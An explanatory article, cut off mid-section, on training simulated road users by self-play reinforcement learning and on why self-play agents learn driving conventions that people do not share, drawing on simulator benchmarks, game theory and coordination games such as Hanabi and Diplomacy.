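# Training simulated road users by self-play so that they drive compatibly with people

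## What simulated road users are for and what is asked of them

An automated vehicle is a car or truck that a computer drives. Its developers train and test the driving software largely in simulation. A program reproduces a stretch of road, places the vehicle on it and computes what happens next, often ten times a second. The simulation also needs drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, because real roads are full of them. Simulated road users whose moves are chosen by a program are called traffic agents. In self-play, one way of making traffic agents, a single learned driver controls every road user in the scene and improves by practising among copies of itself. The method requires few resources and produces agents that reach their destinations without crashing, but they tend to develop habits that people do not share. Much recent research tries to remove these habits while preserving the agents'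 driving skill.

Developers work in simulation because it is cheaper and safer than testing on real roads, and because some events are rare. A car cuts across three lanes of a motorway too seldom for a developer to wait for it to happen on the road. The robotaxi operator Waymo (2026) reported that its vehicles had driven nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles on real streets and billions in virtual worlds. Simulation can also show what would have happened had the car gone ahead instead of giving way, which a recording cannot. It also gives software that learns by trial and error a place to make its errors. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes software that drives in the simulator, collects rewards and penalties for what it does, and adjusts.

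Regulators have started to count simulated evidence too. In June 2026, a UN vehicle standards forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. Manufacturers must back their safety case with simulation, track tests and real-world trials, and show that their virtual tools meet credibility criteria, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). In Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026), Raquel Urtasun, the founder of the self-driving company Waabi, similarly said that developers should prove their simulator is realistic before anyone relies on its driving tests.

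Simulators now produce very realistic images, but the behaviour of their road users is less realistic. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) criticises existing tools for concentrating on graphics and filling the road with simple rule-driven cars or recordings. This is a serious gap because most of the difficulty in driving comes from interactions between road users. For example, whether a merge is safe depends on how the driver behind responds. If the simulated driver responds in a way no person would, the test result reflects the simulator rather than the safety of the merge in real traffic.

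### Replayed, rule-following and scripted traffic

Developers can avoid the problem by testing in open loop. The software proposes a path, an evaluator measures how far it lies from the path a human driver took in the same recorded scene, and the simulated car then follows the human's path regardless. In closed loop, the car goes where the software sends it, which determines what it sees next, so small errors can add up as they do on a real road. Closed loop is the more realistic test, but developers must decide how other road users should respond, such as what the car behind should do if the tested car brakes where the human did not.

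In log replay, one program drives the tested car, and all the other road users repeat their recorded movements exactly. Waymo's engineers call this open-loop simulation, since the surrounding traffic never responds. The recorded movements are those of real people, and replay takes very little computing. It works well only while the tested car does roughly what the original car did. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the nuPlan benchmark with 1,282 hours of recorded driving from four cities, notes that a replayed scene quickly diverges when the software chooses differently from the recorded driver. If the tested car slows for a pedestrian, for example, a replayed car may drive into its rear. In *ReactSim-Bench* (2026), a set of tests in which the tested car deliberately leaves its recorded path, log replay produced many collisions,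 and every learned traffic model produced far fewer.

Replay can make a careful car appear at fault for a crash, but it can also make an aggressive car look safe, and that error is easier to miss. A replayed driver who gave way in the recording will give way again, however aggressively the tested car drives.

The usual fix is to make the other cars follow a rule, most commonly the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). IDM sets a car's acceleration from its speed $v$, the gap $s$ to the car ahead, and the speed $\Delta v$ at which it is closing that gap. *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations* (Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, 2000) used IDM to reproduce traffic jams on German freeways.

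$$\text{acceleration} = a\,\Big[\,1 - (v/v_0)^{\delta} - (s^*/s)^2\,\Big], \qquad \text{where}\quad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

The first part of the bracket describes driving on an open road. The car accelerates at up to $a$ and eases off as it nears its desired speed $v_0$. The exponent $\delta$ sets how abruptly it eases off. The last part accounts for the car in front. The desired gap $s^*$ is the sum of a standstill distance $s_0$, the distance covered in a time headway $T$, and an allowance for closing speed that depends on the comfortable braking rate $b$. When the actual gap falls well below $s^*$, the car brakes. Treiber and colleagues used a desired speed of 120 km/h, a headway of 1.6 seconds, $a$ = 0.73 m/s², $b$ = 1.67 m/s² and $\delta$ = 4. With those values, the desired gap for a car following another at a steady 50 km/h is about 22 metres plus the standstill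 distance. If the car ahead is stationary, the closing-speed term adds another 87 metres, so braking begins early and stays mild.

IDM describes queueing sensibly, but all three of its inputs concern the road directly ahead, so an IDM car cannot respond to anything beside it, behind it or about to cross its path. In nuPlan, IDM cars never leave the centre line of their lane. Pedestrians and cyclists still repeat their recordings, because Karnchanachari and colleagues judged their behaviour too uncooperative to model. If a car cuts in five metres ahead of an IDM car, with both travelling at 50 km/h, the IDM car goes from responding to an open road to needing to brake at more than 14 m/s², which is more than tyres can manage on dry asphalt. A simulator has to cap that figure, but whatever the cap, the IDM car will not respond much like a driver who saw the other car drifting over and had already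 lifted off the accelerator. Software that trains in such traffic may also learn that it can cut in without penalty.

*nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) showed more clearly how far this distorts test results by replacing nuPlan's IDM cars with agents driven by a neural network trained on recorded traffic. The same planners (programs that choose the tested car's path) were run in both kinds of traffic. On the harder set of scenes, a planner built on IDM-style rules scored 75.2 among IDM cars, ahead of the 68.8 scored by a planner that had learned from human driving. Among the learned agents, the rule-based planner fell behind, 67.3 to 75.7. Perhaps more telling, the recorded human driver's own path scored 68.8 among IDM cars and 85.9 among learned agents.

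The reversal may be somewhat inflated, because the traffic and the winning planner both learned from recorded driving and may suit each other. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) also found that some of nuPlan's scoring rules compare the car with the human recording, which penalizes any planner that does not imitate it, even in plain IDM traffic. Even so, a ranking that reverses with the surrounding traffic is a poor basis for choosing a planner. Developers still use both replay and IDM traffic because they are easy to run. *AETHER* (2026), a test environment, offers plain replay and a mixture in which each recorded car follows its recorded path and speed but brakes by the IDM formula for whatever is in front, then catches up with its recorded timing.

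Developers can also script the behaviour by hand, for example by having a van pull out when the tested car is 30 metres away. Scripts are useful for testing a known danger repeatedly, and guidance for safety cases relies on them. DGITM's *Use of scenarios for safety demonstration* (2023), from the French transport ministry, calls for catalogues of scenarios that include reasonably foreseeable unsafe behaviour by others, such as driving the wrong way or crossing suddenly. But if the tested car responds in a way the script's author did not foresee, the script does not specify what the van should do next.

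### Road users that learn

Traffic agents can instead learn to drive by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical score called the reward. The agent's policy is a function, usually a neural network, that maps what the agent observes to probabilities over its next actions. *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (Cornelisse and Vinitsky, 2024) gives an early driving example. Each car observes its own state (speed, size, steering, distance and direction to its goal) and the road and vehicles it can see within 80 metres, in a half-circle ahead. Ten times a second, it chooses one of 651 combinations of acceleration and steering angle. Its reward is 1 if it comes within two metres of its goal inside eight seconds, and 0 otherwise. A car that hits another or leaves the road is removed from the scene, so it can no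 longer earn the reward.

Training changes the network's parameters $\theta$ so as to raise the expected sum of rewards,

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^T r_T\,\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ now the last step, and $\gamma$ a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the many ways a scene can unfold when the policy with parameters $\theta$ drives. Everything the car learns about steering, braking and other traffic, it learns because it helps to raise that number.

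Reinforcement learning with several agents learning in the same scene is called multi-agent reinforcement learning. It is harder than training a single agent because each agent's surroundings keep changing as the others learn. In self-play, the simplest form, every road user runs a copy of the same policy, and each copy acts on its own observation without access to the others' plans. Self-play needs no separate model of other drivers, and because the other road users improve along with the policy, training gets harder as the policy becomes ready for it. The resulting traffic reacts to cars beside and behind as well as ahead, unlike replayed or IDM traffic.

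### Competence and human-compatibility

A simulated road user must be competent, meaning that it reaches its destination without hitting anything or leaving the road. It must also be human-compatible, meaning that real people could share the road with it safely and smoothly. Many learned agents have not been competent. Cornelisse and Vinitsky list some that crash too often once they have to respond to one another and others that get stuck in deadlock. Self-play trains directly for competence, but this does not ensure compatibility because human driving is not the only good solution.

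A merge onto a motorway shows the difference between the two. A car driven by a self-play policy is running out of slip road, and the lane alongside holds a stream of cars. It pulls in six metres in front of an approaching car, travelling 4 metres per second slower. A copy of the same policy drives the approaching car and reacts at the next time step, a tenth of a second later. By then the gap has shrunk by 0.4 metres, and the copy can avoid contact by braking gently, at about 1.4 m/s². Both cars reach their goals and collect the reward, so training reinforces the manoeuvre.

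If a person is driving the car behind instead, and needs a second to notice and reach the brake, four of the six metres are gone, and only hard braking at 4 m/s² prevents a crash. If they need a second and a half, no gap is left when the braking starts. These figures are invented, but Cornelisse and Vinitsky point out that agents trained only with copies of themselves may drive much closer together than human comfort and reaction times allow. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, show a similar scene in which a plain self-play policy drives through narrow gaps, while a policy trained with some human data waits for the others to pass. They also warn that an agent rewarded only for arriving safely may well learn to arrive in reverse, or on the wrong side of the road.

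A policy drives compatibly with people if they can anticipate what it will do and have time to respond. Caution alone does not ensure this. If a car stops at the end of the slip road and waits for the motorway to empty, the driver behind, who expected it to speed up, may run into it. A compatible policy also need not copy the average driver, since a car that leaves more room than most people do causes others little trouble. The same requirement applies whether the policy plays the surrounding traffic in someone else's test or drives the automated vehicle itself. An incompatible policy makes the test misleading in the first case and the vehicle dangerous in the second.

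Researchers have four main remedies, which they often combine. Imitation fits the policy to recorded human driving, most simply by behavioural cloning, which is supervised learning from pairs of observation and action. Designed rewards add terms for lane-keeping, distance, comfort and anything else the designer finds missing, until the driving looks right. A KL penalty keeps the simple reward but adds a training loss that grows as the policy's action probabilities move away from those of an anchor, a fixed model of human driving. Training with varied partners places the learner among road users that are not all copies of itself, as in *DriveZero* (2026), where the self-play scenes mix a few IDM cars with up to ten copies of the policy.

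## How self-play trains a driving policy, step by step

Designed rewards, the KL penalty and varied partners all modify plain self-play. It alternates between letting copies of one policy drive together and adjusting that policy based on how well they drove.

### Driving as a game

Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, model traffic as a partially observed stochastic game. A stochastic game runs in steps. At each step all the players move at once, and their moves together determine what happens next, sometimes with an element of chance. "Partially observed" means that no player has the whole scene in view. The game consists of

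$$\big(\{1,\dots,N\},\; S,\; \{A_i\},\; P,\; \{O_i\},\; \{R_i\},\; \gamma\big).$$

There are $N$ agents. A state $s$ in $S$ consists of the map and the position, speed, size and destination of every road user at one instant. Agent $i$ receives only an observation $o_i = O_i(s)$, and its policy $\pi_i$ turns that into probabilities over the actions in $A_i$. The function $P(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$ gives the probability of each possible next state once all the agents have acted. $R_i$ is agent $i$'s reward and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Each agent still tries to maximise its own expected sum of discounted rewards, $J_i(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_N)$, which depends on everyone's policy because the other agents' actions affect whether it reaches its destination.

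Driving is a general-sum game, in which the total reward depends on how the agents behave, whereas in chess the two players' rewards always sum to zero. Suppose two cars meet where a parked van leaves room for only one, and each earns 1 for arriving and −1 for crashing. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$ per tenth of a second, a car that goes first and arrives after four seconds earns a discounted reward of 0.67, while the car that waits and arrives after six seconds earns 0.55. If both go, they crash and both are penalized. If both wait until time runs out, neither earns anything. The two drivers share an interest in avoiding a crash or a standoff, but each would rather go first. In *Nocturne*, Vinitsky, Lichtlé and colleagues (2022) call this kind of game mixed-motive. The discount also makes a quick arrival worth more than a slow one, without any explicit reward for speed.

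### What each agent observes and does

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues trained their 2026 policies in PufferDrive 2.0, an open-source simulator. Each scene comes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset (WOMD), which contains about 500,000 nine-second traffic recordings with maps. The simulator takes the road layout and up to 32 cars, cyclists and pedestrians from a recording. It places each road user at its first recorded position and sets its last recorded position as its goal. It ignores the recorded movement in between, so plain self-play uses human data only to set up each scene.

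Each agent receives 1,124 numbers ten times a second. Eleven concern the agent itself: its speed, width, length and type, whether it is in a collision, the two coordinates of its goal, and four training settings that this study held constant. Another 217, seven per road user, give the relative position, size, heading and speed of the nearest 31 road users within 50 metres. The remaining 896, seven per piece, describe up to 128 nearby pieces of road, including whether each is a lane, a painted line or a road edge. All positions are relative to the agent, so a left turn looks the same whichever way the street runs.

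The agent does not observe its neighbours' destinations or types, so it can tell a pedestrian from a van only by size and movement. Traffic lights are also absent, and *PufferDrive 2.0* (Cornelisse, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lists support for them as future work.

A neural network with about 650,000 parameters turns these numbers into an action. It runs every neighbour through the same small sub-network and keeps the largest result for each output across all neighbours, so their order does not matter. It processes the pieces of road in the same way. It then combines the results with the agent's own state and passes them through a long short-term memory (LSTM), which carries forward a summary of earlier steps. The network outputs a probability for each possible action and a value, which estimates how much reward the agent can still expect from its present situation.

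An action moves the vehicle up to 3.5 metres forward or back and up to 10 centimetres sideways over the next tenth of a second, and turns it by up to 30 degrees. The network divides each range into steps and assigns each step a probability, and the simulator uses these probabilities to draw the action at random. The simulator then reduces movements that no vehicle could make. For example, it caps acceleration and braking at 8 m/s² and ties sideways movement to forward movement, so a stationary car cannot slide sideways into a parking space.

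The reward is +1 for coming within two metres of the goal, −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. It has no terms for lanes, speed or distance to other cars.

Even with such a simple reward, the designer has to decide what happens after a crash, and this affects what the agents learn. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues compared the options in their 2025 study. If a crashed agent takes a penalty and drives on, an untrained policy collects far more penalties than rewards because it moves almost at random. It may then learn that accelerating leads to penalties and end up standing still. Removing crashed agents without a penalty makes this less of a problem, but the policy gets little practice at the later parts of a scene because most agents vanish within ten steps early in training. The researchers let agents drive on with penalties, and countered the freezing by encouraging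 the policy to keep trying varied actions.

### The PPO update

In the 2026 set-up, 16 parallel processes each simulate 1,024 agents for 32 steps, which yields 524,288 decisions, or about 14.6 hours of driving. The learning rule then adjusts the network. In nearly all self-play driving work, that rule is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017).

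PPO first estimates, for every decision, whether things turned out better or worse than the network had predicted. This quantity is the advantage $\hat A_t$:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} (\gamma \lambda_{\mathrm{GAE}})^k\, \delta_{t+k}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(o_{t+1}) - V(o_t),$$

where $V$ is the network's value estimate. The term $\delta_t$ measures the surprise at a single step. Suppose a car edges out of a side road with a value of 0.6, and a tenth of a second later, with a truck now bearing down on it, its value is 0.2. No reward has arrived yet, but $\delta_t$ is already about −0.4. The sum passes later surprises back to the decisions that led to them, and $\lambda_{\mathrm{GAE}}$ (0.95 here) sets how far back the credit or blame reaches. Because 32 steps cover only 3.2 seconds, the value estimate also stands in for whatever happens after the batch ends.

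The simplest update raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers the others. Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation*, write it as

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M} \hat A_k\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_k \mid o_k),$$

with $\alpha$ the learning rate and $M$ the number of decisions. The difficulty is that the advantages describe the policy that collected the data. After a large change to the policy they may no longer be right, and a single bad step can undo a great deal of training. PPO therefore maximises a clipped objective:

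$$J_{\mathrm{PPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\right)\right], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a_t \mid o_t)}.$$

The ratio $\rho_t$ is the probability of the action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The clip function holds the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, and the 2026 study set $\epsilon$ to 0.2. If the old policy chose an action 10% of the time and it went well, raising its probability improves the objective only up to 12%. If the action went badly, lowering its probability improves the objective only down to 8%. The probability can still move past these limits.

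The minimum matters in the opposite case, where an earlier part of the same update has accidentally cut the good action's probability to 5%, a ratio of 0.5. The clipped term is then fixed at 0.8 times the advantage, so it can't push the probability back up. The unclipped term is smaller, at 0.5 times the advantage, so the minimum selects it and the update raises the probability again.

The training loss also includes the error in the value estimates and a small entropy bonus, which keeps the policy from settling on one action too early. The 2026 study splits each batch into 16 parts and goes through them once. The ratio is exactly 1 throughout the first part, so the clip has no effect until updates on earlier parts have changed the policy. The program then discards the batch and collects a new one with the updated policy. A full run of 20 billion steps takes about 38,000 of these rounds and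 equals about 63 years of driving.

### Learning among other learners

PPO was designed for one learner in a fixed world, and self-play does not offer a fixed world. From the position of agent $i$, the other drivers are part of the surroundings, so the chance of reaching state $s'$ after action $a_i$ is

$$P_\theta(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} P(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i}) \prod_{j \neq i} \pi_\theta(a_j \mid o_j),$$

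where $a_{-i}$ stands for the actions of everyone else. The subscript $\theta$ on the left is the problem. Every update to the policy changes the traffic too, a property called non-stationarity. Early on, the other cars move almost at random, and pulling out in front of one is a gamble. Thousands of rounds later they brake reliably, and the same manoeuvre usually succeeds.

PPO works better than one might expect despite the changing traffic, partly because it never reuses old batches, which would describe traffic that no longer exists. Clipping probably helps too, because all the drivers share one policy, and limiting how much that policy changes also limits how much the traffic changes between rounds.

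The moving target helps because the traffic improves along with the policy, which *TerraZero* (2026), a paper on another self-play driving system, calls an automatic curriculum. To test the value of training in such traffic, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues also trained agents one at a time among replayed human drivers. Those agents caused collisions in only 0.2–0.3% of scenes in log replay, but in 0.8–1.2% when every road user ran a copy of the same policy.

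The earlier study by Cornelisse and Vinitsky shows the same pattern. They trained plain PPO policies on 200 scenes, some by self-play and some alone among recorded traffic, and tested them on 10,000 other scenes. When copies of the policy drove every vehicle, the self-play policy reached 85.7% of its goals and the other policy 77.5%. Among recorded traffic (log replay), the self-play policy reached 67.4% of its goals and collided in 27.3% of cases, while the other policy reached 71.7% and collided in 19.5%. Each policy outperformed the other in the kind of traffic it had trained in, so the self-play curriculum alone does not prepare a policy to drive among people.

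It also doesn't make the scenes harder. Most of the nine-second recordings contain little interaction, so Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues suspect that their agents practise difficult coordination only occasionally. They suggest showing the agents hard scenes more often.

Using one network for all the agents is called parameter sharing. *GPUDrive* (Kazemkhani, Pandya and colleagues, 2024) reports that a WOMD scene has on average about eleven road users that have to move to reach their goals, so each simulated second yields about eleven seconds of experience for the network. The network can still drive a truck differently from a bicycle, because its inputs include the size, type and goal of the road user it is controlling. The copies of the network do not share plans, so two of them at the parked van may both decide to go.

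Designers have more choice about the value estimate. Kazemkhani and colleagues use independent PPO, in which each agent's estimate depends only on what that agent observes. Another option is a centralised critic, a value network that receives the whole scene during training, including the other drivers' destinations. For example, when a car is waiting to turn across the path of an oncoming car that is about to leave the road, a centralised critic can predict that the wait is nearly over. An independent estimate has to average over the cases where the oncoming car turns off and those where it continues, which makes the advantages noisier.

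The critic is needed only in training, so the finished policy can still drive on its own observation. Nocturne, a driving benchmark, has a similar rule: agents may share information such as their goals in training but not in the test. The critic's input grows with the number of agents, and it adds computation at every step. The PufferDrive set-up also keeps its estimates independent, and much of the extra noise probably averages out over the half a million new decisions in every round.

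### Why simulator speed mattered

Nocturne, the simulator that Vinitsky and colleagues released in 2022, ran at roughly 2,000 steps a second, so twenty billion steps would take about 116 days. It runs on ordinary processors, takes its scenes from WOMD and gives each driver a limited cone of vision. After about two days of training, the best agents reached 71.7% of their goals in unseen scenes and collided 20.3% of the time. Results were much worse for vehicles whose recorded paths crossed several others.

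Cornelisse and Vinitsky used the Nocturne simulator for their 2024 study, where 140 million training steps took five days with only 200 scenes. In *Building Digital Twins via GPU-Accelerated Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, a report on that work for a transport research centre funded by the US government, Vinitsky and Cornelisse (2024) describe simulator speed as the bottleneck and GPUDrive as their answer.

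GPUDrive runs hundreds of scenes in parallel on a graphics processor. It also drops redundant points from straight stretches of road, making the maps 10 to 15 times smaller. Its speed peaks at 2.3 million steps a second if every object in the scene is counted, including parked cars. Kazemkhani and colleagues measured about 200,000 when they counted only the agents that have to drive somewhere. Training is slower still because the network also has to choose actions and learn from them. Even so, GPUDrive agents mastered ten scenes in under three minutes, while Nocturne needed about ten hours.

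PufferDrive is a rebuilt version of GPUDrive that removes delays in memory handling and in passing data between the simulator and the learner. Cornelisse, Cheng and colleagues compared all three on the same graphics card, counting only the steps of agents that were learning:

| Simulator | Training steps per second | Time to reach 80% of goals |
|---|---|---|
| Nocturne | 2,000 | about 48 hours |
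| GPUDrive | 50,000 | about 1.7 hours |
| PufferDrive | 320,000 | about 4 minutes |

Training in the 2026 study ran at 390,000 steps a second on a newer consumer graphics card. At that rate, the 140 million steps of the 2024 study would take six minutes. The extra speed let Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues train many policies, varying the number of scenes from 10 to 50,000 and the amount of human data from none to 30 hours.

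The network may now limit training more than the simulator does, as Konstantinidis and colleagues argue. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried to reproduce Gigaflow, a larger self-play system that uses no human driving data. They trained two networks of similar size in PufferDrive for 8–10 days each on one high-end graphics processor. The simpler network gathered 630 years of experience, while a Transformer, which compares every element of the scene with every other, gathered 57. On one set of test routes, the Transformer still completed 84% of the distance on average and the simpler network 56%, so more experience does not always make up for a less capable network.

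### How reliable plain self-play becomes

Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues used GPUDrive to measure how much plain self-play improves with more scenes. They trained policies on 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 WOMD scenes and tested them on 10,000 scenes not used in training. The set-up was even simpler than the one used in 2026. It included only vehicles, with no traffic lights. The network had about 50,000 parameters and no memory, and each agent chose from 91 combinations of acceleration and steering. An agent received a reward of 1 for reaching its goal and lost 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. Training took 24 hours on a single graphics processor.

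With 10,000 or more training scenes, the policies did about as well on new scenes as on the ones they trained on. The policy trained on 10,000 scenes reached 99.81% of its goals in unseen scenes, with a collision rate of 0.44% and an off-road rate of 0.31%. These figures somewhat overstate how well it drives, because many of the agents started next to their goals and only had to stay there. Among agents that had to drive more than two metres, 99.40% reached the goal, 0.5% collided and 0.6% left the road.

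For comparison, the study cites two leading models trained by imitation, whose simulated agents collided in 5–6% of scenes and left the road in 6–12%. The comparison is not exact, because the self-play agents were given their recorded destinations, which imitation models often are not, and had no pedestrians or cyclists around them. The gap is still large enough to be strong evidence that self-play produces competent drivers.

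If each agent has a 1% chance of failing, nearly one in ten scenes with ten agents will contain a failure. In the study, about 9% of test scenes contained one. Roundabouts accounted for 15% of the scenes with the worst collision rates, and busy junctions, fast highways and crowded roads made up much of the rest. Larger vehicles struggled in tight corners and car parks. Agents with distant goals sometimes tried to squeeze past others because they had only nine seconds to reach them.

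The policy also did poorly on tasks it had rarely practised. When the researchers moved the goals behind the cars in 13 scenes, the share of goals reached fell from 100% to 53.5%. Fifteen more minutes of training on those scenes brought it back to 100%, although this shows only that the policy could learn those particular scenes.

The study reports an overall crash rate of about one every 30 minutes of driving, or one every 20 kilometres at 40 km/h. It cites an estimate of one crash per 24,800 kilometres for human drivers in San Francisco, a demanding city. The two rates are not strictly comparable because the simulation counts any contact between two vehicles' outlines as a crash, but definitions alone are unlikely to explain a difference of more than a thousandfold. In the tests, a copy of the policy also drove every moving car, so the results do not show how it drives among people.

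## Why self-play settles on conventions people do not share

Copies of one policy can drive together with almost no crashes and still drive badly with people, because traffic can often run smoothly under more than one convention. Self-play only has to find one of these conventions, and which one it finds depends in large part on chance. A game with two cars and a single decision shows how this happens.

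### The left/right game

Two cars meet on a road without markings. Each driver keeps to their own left or their own right. If both keep left or both keep right, they pass each other and each earns 1. Otherwise they collide and each loses 1.

| | Other car keeps left | Other car keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| This car keeps left | +1 for both | −1 for both |
| This car keeps right | −1 for both | +1 for both |

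A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. This game has two pure equilibria, which involve no randomness. In one, both drivers keep left, and in the other, both keep right. The game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each driver picks a side by coin toss and earns 0 on average. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) treats a social convention as one of several equilibria in a game like this.

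Suppose a self-play policy keeps right with probability $p$. A copy of the policy drives the other car, so that car also keeps right with probability $p$. The average rewards for the two choices are

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{right}] = p - (1-p) = 2p - 1, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{left}] = 1 - 2p.$$

An untrained policy keeps right with probability near $p = 0.5$, where both choices earn about 0. If its random starting weights put $p$ at 0.52, keeping right earns 0.04 on average and keeping left loses 0.04, so the training update raises $p$. At 0.6 the rewards are 0.2 and −0.2, so the update raises $p$ more strongly. The policy ends up always keeping right. If $p$ had started at 0.48, the same process would have led it to always keep left. The final training score is 1 in both cases, so it does not show which side the policy learned to keep to.

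When a policy that keeps left meets a person who keeps right, both lose 1, and this happens every time they meet. Further training among copies can't correct this, because every copy keeps left. A copy that tries keeping right crashes, and the update makes it less likely to keep right again.

Self-play can even favour conventions that strangers are unlikely to match. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and earn a reward only if they pull the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Two sensible strangers would both pull the tenth, since it is the only one that stands out. Self-play settles on one of the other nine, because an agent trained with copies of itself can learn to match them on any lever, and those nine give a higher reward. Two agents from separate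 training runs then match about one time in nine, for an average reward of 0.11.

### Why chess does not have this problem

Self-play has produced superhuman players of chess and Go, which are two-player zero-sum games: whatever one player gains, the other loses. Let $u(x, y)$ be the first player's reward when the players use strategies $x$ and $y$. If $x^*$ belongs to an equilibrium in which the first player earns $v$, then

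$$u(x^*, y) \ge v \quad \text{for every } y.$$

Suppose the first player in a two-player zero-sum game plays an equilibrium strategy, and the equilibrium gives that player $v$. If some opponent strategy $y$ held the first player below $v$, the second player would gain by switching to it, and the original pair would not have been an equilibrium. An opponent who plays strangely therefore cannot push the first player below $v$. Every equilibrium of the game gives the first player the same $v$, so it does not matter which one self-play finds.

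The argument depends on the second player gaining from the first player's losses, which is rarely the case in traffic. A driver who takes the "wrong" side hurts both drivers. The equilibrium rules this out only among drivers who already share the convention, so a person with a different habit will still do it.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, compare competition and cooperation using two small decision trees. In the competitive tree, the agent plans for the best reply and chooses a branch where it expects a payoff of 3. The opponent blunders, and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative tree, the agent chooses a branch that is worth 8 if its partner replies well. The partner makes a mistake, and both get 1, the worst outcome available.

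### Self-play agents among strangers

The board game Diplomacy allows a fairly direct comparison between two-player and seven-player self-play, because the same training method can be used for both versions. Players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe, and in the "no-press" form they cannot talk. One unit can support another's attack only if their orders match exactly, so would-be allies must arrive at the same plan independently. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA by self-play without any human games.

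In the two-player version, which is zero-sum, DORA averaged 78% against top human players over 26 games, after a correction for luck. The players could practise against it beforehand as much as they liked. The inequality above applies only to an exact equilibrium strategy, and DORA's was not exact, since a program trained specifically to exploit it won about 90% of their games.

The results looked very different in seven-player games, where Bakhtin and colleagues tested DORA among other bots rather than people. The most informative opponent was SearchBot, which combines learning from human games with a short search. Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2021) report that SearchBot ranked in the top 2% of human players on a Diplomacy website. Seven equally good players would each score 14.3%. One DORA among six SearchBots scored 11.0%, and one SearchBot among six DORAs scored 1.1%. Skill can make up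 for a poor fit, since DORA scored 22.8% among six copies of an older, weaker bot based on human games.

DORA also did badly among copies of itself trained with a different random seed. Bakhtin and colleagues trained it twice, and a single copy from one run scored only 3.2% or 7.5% among six copies from the other, depending on which run it came from. An agent they trained by a closely related method, but starting from a network trained on human games, scored 36.3% among SearchBots. The starting point apparently determined which equilibrium the training reached. In a later tournament with 62 human participants, two agents that Wu, Lerer and colleagues trained to respond well to a model of human play had the highest average scores among those who played more than two games.

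The same problem arises even in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Players can see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints about colour or number. The team scores up to 25 points by laying down cards in order. Because hints are scarce, good teams use codes in which a hint means more than it literally reveals, and many such codes work equally well. For example, a hint about a card's colour might mean "play this card now".

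Hu and colleagues trained 12 self-play agents by the same method, with different random seeds and network designs. The agents averaged 23.97 points when playing with copies of themselves and 2.52 with one another. One agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with a self-play bot and one with a bot trained by other-play, a variant of self-play designed for unfamiliar partners. Teams with the self-play bot averaged 9.15 points and lost all three lives in 85% of games, while teams with the other-play bot averaged 15.75 points and lost all three lives in 45%. Twenty games per bot is a small sample, but the other-play bot scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks and lower on only three. The self-play bot was the best candidate available and had averaged 20.99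 points with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, so agreement between training runs does not guarantee agreement with people.

*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem in a larger test, using stand-ins for human players built from more than 100,000 recorded two-player Hanabi games. The stand-ins averaged 22.76 points with each other, but a plain self-play agent averaged 10.16 with them over 1,000 games. Among methods that stayed within the benchmark's limits on human data, off-belief learning scored highest, at 21.04, without using any human games. It trains agents to rely at first on what a hint literally reveals, and its score shows that human data is not always necessary. However, strangers can fall back on the literal meaning of a Hanabi hint, whereas nothing about the left side of a road makes it the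 obvious side to drive on.

Carroll and colleagues tested self-play agents with people in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a kitchen and together earn 20 points for each soup they serve. For each of five kitchens, the researchers trained one agent by self-play, one within a small population of learning agents, and one alongside a behavioural-cloning model of human players. Sixty people recruited online each played with one type of agent in all five kitchens.

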